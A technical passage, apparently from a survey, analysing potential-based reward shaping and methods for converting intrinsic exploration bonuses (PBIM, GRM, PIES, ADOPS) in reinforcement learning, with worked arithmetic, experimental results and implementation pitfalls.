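The entropy bonus fails because of its size. If the last ten pulls were all different, the bonus is at least 23 per step, while always pulling the right lever earns 10 and no bonus. The agent can therefore get a higher shaped return by pulling the right lever only once in ten. With a bonus a tenth as large, always pulling the right lever would be best, so the experiment shows the danger of an entropy bonus at one particular scale. (The paper's appendix gives the bonus a minus sign, which would penalise variety and contradict the reported results.)

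The experiment is also a weak test of Theorem 4.3. The requirement that the potential never fall matters only when episodes end, and this task never ends. With γ below 1, the boundary term therefore vanishes for any bounded potential, so even the entropy of the last ten pulls, which can fall, would have been a safe potential here.

### Mountain Car

The second experiment does have episodes. In Mountain Car, a standard control task, a car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag on one hill. Its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it must first drive up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. The researchers trained PPO with γ = 0.99 and ten random seeds per condition.

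They based all three shaping rewards on displacement, the car's horizontal distance from the bottom of the valley:

| Shaping reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Current displacement, times 4 | Went farther up the slopes early in training, then learned to avoid the flag |
| Potential-based, from current displacement, times 10 | Preserved the optimum but did not help learning |
| Potential-based, from the greatest displacement so far, times 10 | Went farther sooner and learned to reach the flag faster |

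The car receives the first reward for staying uphill. At a scale of 4, any step with a displacement above 0.25 adds more reward than the 1 subtracted for taking the step, so a car that keeps swinging high enough gains reward by never finishing. Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that the harm depends on the scale.

They suggest that the second reward did not help because the car has to roll back down to build momentum. If it moves from a displacement of 0.40 to 0.44, the potential rises from 4.0 to 4.4, and the shaping reward is 0.99 × 4.4 − 4.0, or about 0.36. Rolling back to 0.40 then gives a shaping reward of −0.44. The farther the car climbs, the more reward it loses on the way down.

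The third potential stays where it is when the car rolls back. The researchers smoothed it, because the car sometimes sets a record by chance before it can reliably get that far. At each step, the program calculates

new value = ½ × old value + ½ × the larger of the old value and the current displacement.

A car with a value of 0.40 that briefly reaches 0.44 gets a new value of 0.42. Its shaping reward is 0.99 × 4.2 − 4.0, or about 0.16, and the penalty for rolling back is then only 0.04. The smoothed value still never falls, and the width of the track limits it. PPO ran 16 copies of the environment in parallel, each with its own record, which carried over between episodes.

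Lidayan and colleagues write that this version preserves the optimum at any scale. The guarantee does eventually hold at any scale, but a larger scale can delay it. The experiment supports the claim that a potential over the agent's history can do better than one over the current state. The researchers also corrected for episode length, but the experiment does not test that correction, because omitting it would have done little harm. If the record settled at 0.8, the uncorrected shaping rewards would total about −5.1 in an episode of 100 steps and −6.9 in one of 200. They would therefore favour reaching the flag sooner, as the real reward does.

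### What a potential may depend on

The car's record is easy to describe and update. Other potentials depend on parts of the learning program that are much harder to track. Bahrpeyma places them, along with the timetables and visit counts discussed earlier, in a list of five cases, each with the decision problem to which a guarantee could apply:

| The potential depends on | Example | Where a guarantee could apply |
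|---|---|---|
| A timetable fixed in advance | A potential that fades with the step number | The environment's state together with the time |
| A statistic with its own update rule | A belief, or a summary of visit counts | The environment's state together with the statistic |
| The learner's internal quantities | Network weights, stored experience or the current policy | A process that includes all those quantities |
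| The full history, which no statistic can summarise | A potential that needs the complete record | Histories |
| Information from later in training | An old step whose arrival potential the program recalculates, but not its departure potential | Nowhere, because the terms no longer cancel |

In the second case, the statistic's next value must depend only on the current situation and what happens next. The car's smoothed record meets this requirement because the program computes it from the previous record and the new position.

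According to Bahrpeyma, usually only the first two cases allow a claim that a designer can check in the original environment, and the second does so only if the designer states that the statistic is sufficient. A process that includes a network's weights is mathematically well defined, but it is enormous, changes as the learner changes and differs between learners. Standard results in reinforcement learning also require the process to be stationary, meaning that its rules stay fixed over time, and this remains to be shown. As with visit counts, Bahrpeyma warns that a guarantee for the larger process is not a guarantee for the original environment, even though people may call both results "invariance".

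Theorem 4.3 applies to the original environment even when the potential comes from inside the learner, because its guarantee is weaker than invariance and it restricts how the potential may change. The best accuracy that an agent's predictive model has achieved on a fixed set of examples would qualify, since it never falls and has an upper limit. The learner's current value estimates would not qualify, because they can be wrong in ways that recreate the television problem. This happens if a network mistakenly values a corner of the maze at 5, and correcting that estimate does not prevent a similar error elsewhere.

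Setting the final potential to zero removes that incentive, because every policy's return then shifts by the same starting potential. This can fail if the potential is computed from the current policy, because the starting potential may then differ between policies. Suppose φ is the entropy, in bits, of the agent's choice among four actions. A policy that chooses uniformly starts each episode with a potential of 2, and one that always takes the same action starts with 0. With a final potential of zero, their shaping rewards total −2 and 0, so the shaping favours the predictable policy by 2, even if the uniform policy earns more real reward.

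## Converting an existing intrinsic reward

A designer who already has a working intrinsic reward, such as curiosity, may want to keep it and remove only the incentive to collect it at the expense of the task. The training program can replace the reward with potentials, add it and subtract it later, gradually reduce it to zero, or correct it wherever it would change which action is best. These methods have different guarantees, and agents learn much better with some than with others.

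### Splitting curiosity into two potentials

The curiosity reward is a constant, η/2, times the squared prediction error of the agent's dynamics model, which predicts the next observation. That error is unsafe as a potential in ordinary training because it can fall and rise again.

Lidayan and colleagues observe that the error serves two purposes. It draws the agent to unfamiliar states, and it rewards experience that improves the dynamics model. They give each purpose a potential of its own:

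- **Novelty of the state.** φ₁(s) is the error that a fixed model makes when it predicts features of state s. The idea resembles random network distillation (RND), a bonus for states where a predictor fails to match the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network. As long as the program leaves the model alone during an episode, φ₁ depends only on the state.
- **Accuracy of the dynamics model.** The program keeps a fixed set of transitions and measures how far the model's average error on them has fallen since the start of training. φ₂(h) is the best accuracy so far, smoothed like the car's record in Mountain Car.

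The new shaping reward is

F = γ(φ₁(s′) + φ₂(h′)) − (φ₁(s) + φ₂(h)).

If the average error on the fixed transitions has fallen from an initial 2.0 to 1.2, the accuracy is 0.8. A φ₂ of 0.6 would then rise to 0.7, halfway to the accuracy. Watching the noisy television can't keep raising φ₂, because no model can predict it better than chance. The second potential also addresses a weakness of RND, which may neglect places where familiar-looking states follow one another in unfamiliar ways.

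The program can retrain the fixed model and choose new transitions every few batches to keep the incentives from becoming outdated. Lidayan and colleagues require that the agent's behaviour during an episode not affect the fixed model in that episode, and that the transitions stay the same long enough for φ₂ to converge. Each new set of transitions can start another period in which φ₂ outweighs the real reward.

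The test of the conversion used a corridor of eight positions, S0 to S7. The agent starts at S0, and the only real reward is at S7. It can move left, move right or watch television. Watching at S1 or S2 sends it to one of those two positions at random, and watching anywhere else does nothing. The dynamics model predicts the outcome it has seen most often, so it learns each ordinary move after one try but is wrong about the television at S1 and S2 half the time. At η = 4, watching there earns an average bonus of 1 per step, no matter how long the agent continues. With η at 4 or more, a Q-learning agent reliably settled on watching television and collected almost no real reward.

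For the converted version, the researchers wrote the fixed model by hand, setting its error to 0 at S0, 1 from S1 to S3, and 3 from S4 to S7. With γ = 0.95, φ₁ alone gives the agent 0.95 × 3 − 1 = 1.85 for stepping from S3 to S4 and −0.05 for watching television. On average over 20 runs, the agent reached the reward sooner than without any bonus and did not settle on the television. Each potential also helped when used alone.

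This is a favourable test because φ₁ is highest in the half of the corridor that contains the reward, so it also helps guide the agent towards the reward. A trained model's errors would be largest in the most unfamiliar states, which might be far from the reward.

φ₁ still needs a final value of zero in every episode, while φ₂ should carry over to the next. The test does not show that φ₁ needs this, because leaving φ₁ as it is would favour the goal. It would add a boundary term of 0.95⁸ × 3, or about 2.0, for ending at S7 and only about 0.7 for ending at the television.

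The timing of model updates also matters. The corridor's dynamics model learns from every transition. If a program updated its model only between episodes, φ₂ would stay constant during each episode and give the agent no guidance about where to look.

### Paying the bonus back at the end

Splitting a bonus takes some design work for each new kind of bonus. Forbes and colleagues propose a conversion that works without knowing what the bonus measures, which they call potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its usual bonus F on every step except the last. On the last of N steps it receives, instead of a bonus,

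−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

The last step's reward subtracts each earlier bonus, divided by γ once for every step of delay. Suppose an episode has three steps, γ is 0.9 and the bonuses are 0.81, 1.8 and 3. The agent receives 0.81 and 1.8, and then −(0.81/0.81 + 1.8/0.9) = −3 instead of the third bonus. The discounted sum is 0.81 + 1.62 − 2.43 = 0, as it is for every episode.

A designer can write any bonus as a difference in potential, but the boundary term may then equal the whole discounted bonus, as in the television example. PBIM sets the final potential to cancel that total.

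Forbes and colleagues derive a general condition for this kind of shaping. After the intermediate terms cancel, the discounted shaping rewards from step t onwards sum to γᴺ⁻ᵗφ_N − φ_t, and the expected value of this sum must be the same for every action the agent could take at step t. Earlier methods made each term independent of the action, but PBIM allows both terms to depend on it because the dependence cancels when they are combined.

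In the three-step example, an agent at step 1 has already received 0.81. The rest of the episode is worth −0.9 whether or not the agent earns the bonus of 1.8 at this step. If it does, the value is 1.8 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.9. If it earns nothing, the later deduction covers only the first bonus, so the value is 0 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.9.

An intrinsic reward can be converted into potential-based shaping only if it does not depend on actions the agent takes afterwards. Curiosity, RND and visit counts meet this condition, but empowerment generally does not, because a state's empowerment depends partly on what the agent does next.

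Most exploration bonuses are positive, so under PBIM the agent gets many small rewards and then one large penalty at the end of the episode. It may temporarily learn to avoid the places it reaches late in an episode, though in an exploration task those are often the places it should visit. Forbes and colleagues therefore also define a normalised version, which subtracts the recent average bonus from each bonus before giving it to the agent. The last step then cancels these adjusted bonuses. Both versions have the same guarantee.

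### Paying it back sooner

Nothing in the argument requires the repayment to wait until the last step. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* generalises PBIM to generalized reward matching (GRM), in which a matching function m(t, i) gives the share of the bonus from step i that the agent repays at step t:

F′_t = F_t − Σ m(t, i) F_i / γᵗ⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs over all steps i up to t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and the agent must not repay a bonus before receiving it. The bonus itself must still not depend on later actions.

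The researchers tested matching functions with a fixed delay D. The agent repays each bonus D steps after receiving it, or on the last step if that comes first. (The printed matching function accidentally leaves one bonus unpaid, but the reward formula that follows it is correct.) For the same three-step episode, some possible repayments are:

| Step | Original bonus | Repay after one step | Repay the first bonus half at step 1, half at step 2 | Repay at the end (PBIM) |
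|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | −2.5 | −3 |
| Discounted sum | 4.86 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a delay of one step, the shaping reward is F_t − F_{t−1}/γ in the middle of an episode. This is ordinary potential-based shaping, where the potential is the latest bonus divided by γ and is zero at the start and end of the episode. The agent gains when the bonus rises and loses when it falls.

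The researchers also prove that every shaping reward that meets their potential-based condition has an equivalent GRM form, and that every GRM reward meets the condition. GRM therefore adds no new shaping rewards in principle, but it is useful in practice because a designer can apply it to a finished bonus without working out the potential.

### Results with keys and cliffs

Both papers test their methods in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent sees only part of the grid and has at most 640 steps. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. The agent also receives a bonus of α/n, where n is the number of times it has been in the same position during the episode, with separate counts for when it has the key and when it doesn't.

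This bonus can give the agent a reason to delay reaching the goal. Waiting one step next to the goal reduces the discounted goal reward by 1 − γ, but earns a bonus of α/(n + 1) if the agent has visited that cell n times. At α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, even the first wait earns only 0.0025 and loses 0.01. At α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, it earns 0.0125 and loses 0.005, so the agent gains by waiting.

The researchers trained PPO with a recurrent network for 10 million steps. Each cell of the table gives the number of steps until the agent converged, in millions, followed by the average length of an episode afterwards:

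| Bonus | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95; 35.9 | failed | failed |
| Plain | 1.46; 37.3 | 2.88; 60.5 | 6.07; 62.0 |
| PBIM | 2.29; 37.1 | failed | failed |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.67; 36.4 | 1.67; 51.8 | 1.26; 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 5.39; 36.2 | failed | 5.86; 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 8.71; 36.9 | 2.62; 36.3 | 1.67; 37.5 |
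| GRM, D = 10 | 1.01; 37.4 | 1.17; 37.6 | 1.18; 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 1.85; 36.8 | 1.50; 37.1 | 1.19; 38.0 |

In the second and third settings, the plain bonus slows the agent down, as expected. The agent solves the task but takes about 60 steps. Normalised PBIM reduces this to about 51, and GRM with a delay of 10 reduces it to about 37. Both versions of PBIM have the same optimal policies, but in these settings the normalised version learned the task and the other never did. A designer therefore can't use the guarantee to predict which version will learn.

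The researchers suggest that GRM with D = 1 and no normalisation does badly at high γ because it penalises agents for staying in novel areas. The arithmetic doesn't obviously support this. If the bonus stays at F, the penalty per step is F(1 − γ)/γ, which falls as γ rises, from about 1% of F at γ = 0.99 to 0.5% at γ = 0.995.

Each cell also appears to come from a single training run with 16 parallel copies of the environment. The significance tests compare recordings from the end of those runs, so they can't distinguish a better method from chance variation between training runs.

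The second experiment, Cliff Walking, tests whether the conversions can neutralise a bonus that the agent doesn't need. The agent walks along the edge of a cliff to a goal 13 moves away. Each move earns a reward of −1, falling off earns −100 and ends the episode, and reaching the goal earns 100, so the best possible total is 88. Forbes and colleagues trained a tabular Q-learner ten times with each kind of bonus. It never learned to reach the goal with plain RND or unnormalised PBIM, but with normalised PBIM it did as well as with no bonus.

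*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* reran the experiment, reducing the share of random actions to its minimum of 10% after 180 episodes instead of 2250 and training for 5000 episodes instead of 4000. This time the agent with plain RND learned to reach the goal, but it needed about 4000 episodes to match the returns of the others, while the agent without a bonus needed about 500. Only the agent without a bonus and the two with D = 1 took the shortest path in all ten runs. Slow learning, rather than a preference for the bonus, may therefore explain at least part of the harm in the first experiment.

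The researchers also tried a cliff 50 squares long, where an agent is much less likely to succeed by chance. In the 2024 experiment, agents with normalised PBIM earned significantly more reward than agents with no bonus, but no agent found a stable route, and most episodes seem to have ended in the cliff. In the later experiment, every agent came within a step or two of the best route, including the one without a bonus. The two papers list the same settings for this task, so the difference must come from something they don't list. These results are therefore weak evidence for PBIM.

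### Why late repayment fails in long episodes

The tasks so far take between 13 and about 50 steps once the agent has learned them. In longer episodes the repayment grows quickly, because PBIM divides each bonus by γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 leads to these repayments:

| Delay in steps | Repayment |
|---|---|
| 10 | −1.11 |
| 100 | −2.73 |
| 500 | −152 |
| 1000 | about −23,000 |

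If an agent received a bonus of 1 on each of 1000 steps, cancelling those bonuses on the next step would take a penalty of about 2.3 million. This is mathematically correct, since a reward of −23,000 discounted over 1000 steps is worth −1. But a neural network has to estimate the value of late states, and a 0.1% error in an estimate of −23,000 is 23, far more than a goal worth 1. The penalty also depends on every bonus in the episode so far, which the agent's current observation may not reveal.

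Normalising the bonus doesn't solve this. A bonus that is 0.1 above average at step 0 still reduces the agent's reward at step 1000 by about 2,300.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports this failure in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes and very rare rewards. With PBIM, the agent never scored any points, and its policy almost immediately put nearly all its probability on single actions. The researchers blame the final reward, which they write as −U₀/γᴺ⁻¹, where U₀ is the discounted sum of the earlier bonuses. They conclude that in long episodes this penalty explodes and prevents further learning. (Their general formula for PBIM has one factor of 1/γ too many, so a designer should take it from the 2024 paper.)

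Their explanation agrees with the arithmetic above and with a search over delays, in which shorter delays consistently did better in single runs. But it does not explain why GRM with D = 1 still did significantly worse than plain RND. With a delay of one step and γ = 0.99, the repayment is only about 1% larger than the bonus, so the rewards don't explode. A likely reason is that the agent loses each bonus before it has had much effect. A delay of 10 worked best in DoorKey, so designers have to tune the delay for each task.

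### Fading the bonus out

Behboudian and colleagues proposed policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES) in 2022, which avoids repayment. It multiplies the shaping part of the agent's value by a coefficient ζ that starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. With C = 1000, the shaping has half its original weight after 500 episodes and none after 1000.

Once ζ is zero, the agent trains on the real reward alone, so the optimal policies are those of the task. The designer knows in advance when this protection begins, whereas Theorem 4.3 guarantees only that its protection begins at some unknown step. Before ζ reaches zero, PIES provides no guarantee, and afterwards the agent has no bonus to help it explore. The designer has to choose C so that the agent has enough time both to explore with the bonus and to learn without it.

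PIES seems not to have found such a balance in Montezuma's Revenge. It applied ζ to the RND bonus and lowered ζ by 1/15,000 after each training iteration, so that ζ reached zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped rapidly as ζ approached zero and never recovered. When the real reward is extremely rare, an agent may need the bonus even to maintain what it has learned.

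### Correcting the bonus from value estimates

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* proposes ADOPS, a method that raises or lowers the bonus according to the agent's own estimates of which actions are good. The training program must estimate real and intrinsic returns separately. Write V_E and V_I for the real and intrinsic values of the current state under the current policy, and Q_E for the real value of the action. The program computes

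Ω = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F

and adds a correction to the bonus F:

- If the action is worse than the policy's average by real value (Q_E < V_E), the correction is the smaller of 0 and Ω − ε, where ε is a tiny positive number.
- If the action is at least as good as the average, the correction is the larger of 0 and Ω.

Suppose V_E is 5, V_I is 3 and γ is 0.9. An action with a real value of 4 earns a bonus of 6 and leads to a state with an intrinsic value of 2. Its combined value is 4 + 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8, which is higher than the policy's average of 8, so the agent would prefer it even though its real value is below V_E. Here Ω is 1 + 3 − 1.8 − 6 = −3.8. The correction lowers the bonus from 6 to just under 2.2, which brings the combined value to just under 8. If the original bonus had been 1, the combined value would have been 6.8, already below 8, and the program would have left the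 bonus unchanged.

Suppose another action has a real value of 5.5, earns no bonus and also leads to a state with an intrinsic value of 2. Its combined value is 7.3, so the agent would avoid it even though it is better than average. The correction adds 0.7 and raises the total to 8.

PBIM and GRM make the total intrinsic return the same for every action, but ADOPS does not need to. A poor action can keep some of its bonus as long as the bonus doesn't make it look better than a good one. Some shaping rewards of this kind provably preserve the optimal policies but have no form that meets the potential-based condition. ADOPS also works in tasks that never end and with bonuses that depend on later actions.

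The proof assumes that the learning algorithm's value estimates converge and that the algorithm does not settle on an "unstable" policy. A policy is unstable if changing its action in one state looks at least as good under the current policy, but changing back would look strictly worse after the switch. A learner that explores small changes should eventually leave such a policy. The proof needs this second assumption because the correction is calculated from the current policy, so it changes when the policy does.

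The guarantee therefore applies at convergence, and the correction can do harm early in training. Before the agent has found any real reward, V_E and Q_E are both close to zero and mostly noise, so whether the program lowers or raises a bonus depends on chance. A variant called ADOPES is meant to reduce this harm by multiplying the correction by a coefficient that rises from 0 to 1 during training. The agent begins with the plain bonus, as in PIES, but keeps receiving a corrected bonus until training ends.

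Montezuma's Revenge suits the test because RND can distort behaviour there. Once the easy novelty has run out, agents tend to seek danger, a habit that researchers have nicknamed "dancing with skulls". The comparison with plain RND, which had 20 runs, came out as follows:

| Method | Runs | Real score compared with plain RND |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM, with and without normalisation | 1 each | No points at all |
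| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 10 | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| GRM, D = 1 | 10 | Lower (p = 0.031) |
| PIES | 20 | Lower, not quite significant (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher, with no significant difference reported |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |
| ADOPES with half the bonus | 20 | Higher, with no significant difference reported |

All three versions of ADOPS beat PIES, with p-values below 0.0001. The evidence that they beat plain RND is much weaker. Only one version did so significantly (p = 0.038), and that result would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons.

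The size of the bonus may also matter. ADOPES learned faster with half the bonus, and PIES did well while its coefficient was falling. The researchers infer that the default RND coefficient of 1 was probably too high. Their main comparison doesn't include plain RND with half the bonus, so a better-tuned bonus might have closed some of the gap without any correction.

### Does repayment undervalue information?

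Lidayan and colleagues object to both PBIM's repayment and a final potential of zero because the information that the bonus measures stays useful in later episodes.

Suppose two routes to a goal take 30 steps each, and one passes through an unexplored room that might contain a shortcut. Under PBIM, both routes have the same shaped return because PBIM later cancels any reward the agent received for exploring. If the potential is instead the number of rooms visited, and this count carries over between episodes, the route through the unexplored room has the higher shaped return until the agent has seen that room.

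But the same incentive could make the agent choose the new route even if it took 31 steps or missed the goal entirely. PBIM prevents this from the first episode. Lidayan and colleagues accept the distortion while the potential can still rise. The better choice depends on whether the designer cares more about the return during training or about what the agent eventually discovers.

Forbes and colleagues had already partly answered this when they explained why PBIM subtracts the bonus so late. The agent still receives the bonus immediately after exploring, and the long delay makes it hard for the agent to discover that the bonus adds nothing in the end. The agent follows the bonus at first and stops as its value estimates improve. The subtraction also removes only reward, so the agent keeps what it has learned.

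How well this solution works depends on the delay. A long delay preserves the bonus's guidance, but the amount subtracted later becomes extremely large in long episodes. Shortening the delay avoids this problem but cancels the guidance almost at once. Forbes and colleagues found that normalised PBIM was slightly slower than the plain bonus in the easiest DoorKey setting. They suggest that the agent learned to ignore the bonus before it had solved the task.

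The experiments don't settle the dispute. DoorKey's bonus counts visits within a single episode and then resets, so it doesn't measure lasting knowledge and the objection hardly applies. RND measures familiarity over all of training. The poor result of GRM with D = 1 in Montezuma's Revenge is consistent with the objection, but the short delay could explain it equally well. Lidayan and colleagues did not test PBIM or GRM themselves.

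Where nothing carries over between episodes, as in the two-armed bandit task, the objection does not arise.

### Choosing a conversion

The main considerations are how long the episodes are, whether knowledge carries over between them, and whether the agent can eventually do without the bonus.

| Conversion | Suits | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split into potentials | Bonuses that measure lasting knowledge | Exact for the novelty part if its final potential is zero; eventual and approximate for the accuracy part | Design work for each bonus, and an unknown waiting time |
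| PBIM, normalised | Short episodes and a bonus that ignores later actions | Exact in every episode | Repayments that grow exponentially with the delay |
| GRM with a short delay | Somewhat longer episodes and the same kind of bonus | Exact in every episode | A delay to tune, and weaker hints if it is very short |
| PIES | Tasks the agent can keep learning without a bonus | Exact once the bonus reaches zero | No help afterwards, and no protection before |
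| ADOPS or ADOPES | Long episodes in which the agent always needs a bonus | At convergence, if the value estimates converge and the policy is stable | Separate value estimates, and evidence from only one game |

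## Checking the conditions in a real training system

The guarantees apply to the rewards the learner actually trains on. A typical program computes γφ(s′) − φ(s) and may then clip the result, rescale it, store it or add it to rewards from later steps. Any of these operations can stop the potentials from cancelling, and the program will still run without an error.

### A missing or mismatched discount

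If the code computes φ(s′) − φ(s), each step pays (1 − γ)φ(s′) too much. Over a whole run the surplus is

(1 − γ)(φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …),

which rewards the agent for spending time in states of high potential. Suppose the agent stands next to a goal worth 1, in a state with a potential of 10, and γ is 0.99. The goal ends the episode and has a potential of zero, so stepping into it gives 1 − 10 = −9 with or without the factor γ. With correct shaping, waiting costs 0.1 per step, or 10 in total, so entering the goal is better by 1. Without γ, waiting costs nothing, so it beats entering the goal by 9.

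An agent trained with this fault may approach the goal and then stay beside it. The quickest test is to make the agent stand still for one step in a state with a nonzero potential. The shaping reward should be (γ − 1)φ(s), here −0.1, but the faulty code returns 0.

A subtler version occurs when the shaping code keeps its own copy of γ. If that copy is 0.99 and someone later raises the learner's discount factor to 0.995, the shaping reward at each step is 0.005φ(s′) too low. An agent that stays at a potential of 10 forever then loses an extra 10 in total, so the test should read γ from the learner's settings. Atari programs that repeat each action for four frames and add up the rewards should compute shaping once per decision, because the potentials of the three middle frames don't fully cancel if shaping is computed on every frame.

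A paper or code library may use the word "potential" for a reward that doesn't have the form potential-based shaping requires. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots with a potential that measures how well the scene matches a written description of the goal. The reward uses either the potential itself or its undiscounted change, plus a bonus that grows as the robot nears completion. The researchers report faster learning and higher success rates than with hand-crafted rewards alone. But at the default settings, a robot that holds still at a potential of 0.8 receives about 0.37 per step from the bonus alone, or a discounted total of about 37 at γ = 0.99. If success ended the episode and gave a reward of less than 37, the robot could get more reward by staying just short of success.

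### Clipping

Many programs clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1 to keep single updates from becoming too large. In a loop of four states with potentials 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and with γ = 1 for simplicity, the shaping rewards for one lap are +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 and −1.5, which add up to zero. Clipping changes the −1.5 to −1, so the agent gains 0.5 per lap. With γ = 0.99 the gain is slightly smaller, but the discounted total from endless laps is still about 12, far more than a goal reward of 1.

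Clipping can distort shaping rewards because the agent often gains them in small amounts and loses them all at once, especially at the end of an episode. In the two-armed bandit task, an agent that won on its first pull and never switched received −9 on the last step. Clipping that to −1 would add 8 × 0.8⁹, or about 1.07, to its discounted return, restoring the boundary term that the final potential of zero was meant to remove.

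To detect the fault, the program can count the steps on which clipping changes the reward. If there are any, the designer can limit the potential instead, because a clipped potential is still a potential. Keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5 keeps every shaping reward between −1 and 1. A program that must clip the real reward should do so before adding the shaping reward. (Clipping the real reward can change the task itself, with or without shaping.)

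### Normalisation

Dividing all rewards by the same fixed number changes nothing important, but most programs divide by a running estimate of how widely the rewards vary. Call this estimate σ. The agent gains γφ(s₁) on arriving in s₁, divided by the current σ₀, and loses φ(s₁) on leaving, divided by the newer σ₁. After discounting, this leaves

γφ(s₁)(1/σ₀ − 1/σ₁).

With a potential of 10 and γ close to 1, a rise in σ from 2 to 2.01 leaves an error of about 0.025. Early in training, σ might jump from 1 to 2 in a few steps, which would leave an error of about 5. The error fades as σ settles, so it typically appears as a mismatch that starts large and then shrinks. Freezing σ should make the mismatch disappear.

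Some programs also subtract the average reward. This has the same effect as a constant reward or penalty per step, so it can change which episode length the agent prefers.

Bahrpeyma points out that normalising the combined reward changes the relative weight of the real and shaping parts, and suggests monitoring them separately. Giving the shaping reward its own running divisor doesn't restore the cancellation. Dividing the potentials instead does, with a shaping reward of γφ(s′)/σ₁ − φ(s)/σ₀, where σ₀ and σ₁ are the divisor's values when the agent arrives at s and s′. The scaled potential changes over time, which Devlin and Kudenko's theorem allows if the value calculated when the agent arrives at a state is still used when it leaves.

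### Stored transitions

DQN and many other algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. If the potential has changed since a step was stored, the designer has to choose which version to use. Bahrpeyma distinguishes recomputing both potentials of a stored step from recomputing only one, two practices that people often confuse.

Suppose the potentials of A and B were 1 and 2 when the agent moved between them, and have since risen to 3 and 4. With γ = 0.9, the stored steps could carry these shaping rewards:

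| Stored step | Original potentials | Both potentials updated | Only the arrival potential updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| B to A | −1.1 | −1.3 | 0.7 |
| Discounted sum of the round trip | −0.19 | −0.57 | 3.23 |

If the program updates only the arrival potential, φ(s′), the agent receives positive shaping reward both for moving from A to B and for moving back, so it learns to alternate between them. This can happen when the buffer stores φ(s) as the agent acts but the program computes φ(s′) later with the latest network. Shaping rewards in the sampled batches would then change abruptly after each update of the potential. To detect this, the program can save a version number with each potential and check that every stored step uses a permitted pair of versions.

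Updating both potentials gives each step the form the 1999 theorem requires, but every update then gives the learner a new shaped task with new action values to learn. Keeping the original rewards doesn't avoid this, because a batch then mixes steps from many versions of the potential, and the same state can have several conflicting target values.

Bahrpeyma suggests holding the potential fixed for a period and emptying or reweighting the buffer when it changes, or limiting how fast it changes. The first option wastes experience, and the second only reduces the error. Programs that sum rewards over several steps must also avoid mixing incompatible versions of the potential in one sum. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which option works best. PPO discards its data after each round of updates, so it avoids the problem with stored data, but it still has to adapt to a changing reward.

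Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, update both the potential and the stored shaping rewards. Their program asks a vision-language model which of two images is closer to the goal, trains the potential on the answers, and recomputes all the shaping rewards in the buffer after each update. They cite the 2012 theorem on changing potentials in support. However, that theorem does not cover relabelled data under Bahrpeyma's distinction, by which the learner is solving a series of tasks, each with a fixed potential.

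They also keep the potential below 0.9, while the reward for reaching the goal is 1. The step into the goal gives 1 − φ(s), which is always at least 0.1. A higher potential would not change the optimal policy, but the agent's first success could then give a negative reward.

A potential copied from the learner's own value estimates can create a feedback loop. Suppose a state has a real value of 10 and the potential starts at 0. The learner's estimate settles at 10, and the program copies it into the potential. The shaped value of the state is now 10 − 10 = 0, so the estimate falls to 0, the program copies that into the potential, and the cycle repeats. Adding the current potential to the estimate before copying the result would stop the oscillation. Bahrpeyma notes that researchers have analysed such loops for tables of values, but their results do not cover neural networks trained on replayed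 data.

### What a preserved optimum leaves open

Even if the code has none of these faults, an agent can learn worse with shaping than without it, because the theorems do not cover learning speed, early stopping or the errors of a neural network.

Adding a constant to the potential, for example, leaves the optimal policies unchanged if terminal states keep a potential of zero. But in an earlier paper, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko found that the constant can determine whether an agent learns the task at all.

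The reason lies in the first few updates. Suppose all of a Q-learner's estimates start at the same value, Q₀. The first time it tries an action, its estimate rises only if

shaped reward > (1 − γ)Q₀.

The learner then tends to repeat actions whose estimates rose and avoid those whose estimates fell. Useful shaping should therefore put good steps above this threshold and bad steps below it. The researchers do this by adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which adds b to the reward for every step that does not end the episode. They recommend b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the usual real reward per step.

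Even the ideal potential, φ = V, depends on the starting estimates. In a grid of 25 by 25 squares, a learner with this potential failed to converge within 100,000 steps when its estimates started at −1 or at 1. It converged quickly from 0, and a slightly different starting value made its behaviour more stable. (The paper gives that value as 0.01, but its argument requires a number slightly below zero.)

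The researchers then tested different values of b with γ = 0.95 in the grid tasks and 0.99 in the others:

| Task and learner | Real reward | Recommended b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Q-learning, 5 runs | 1 at the goal | (1 − γ)Q₀ | Only the recommended b converged within 250,000 steps |
| Grid, Q-learning, 5 runs | −1 per step | 1 + (1 − γ)Q₀ | Only the recommended b led to the optimal policy in time, and not in every run |
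| Cart Pole, DQN, 10 runs | 1 per step | about −1 | Zero and negative values beat no shaping; positive values scored close to zero |
| Mountain Car, DQN, 10 runs | −1 per step | about 1 | Only 0 and 1 solved the task reliably, and 1 did best |

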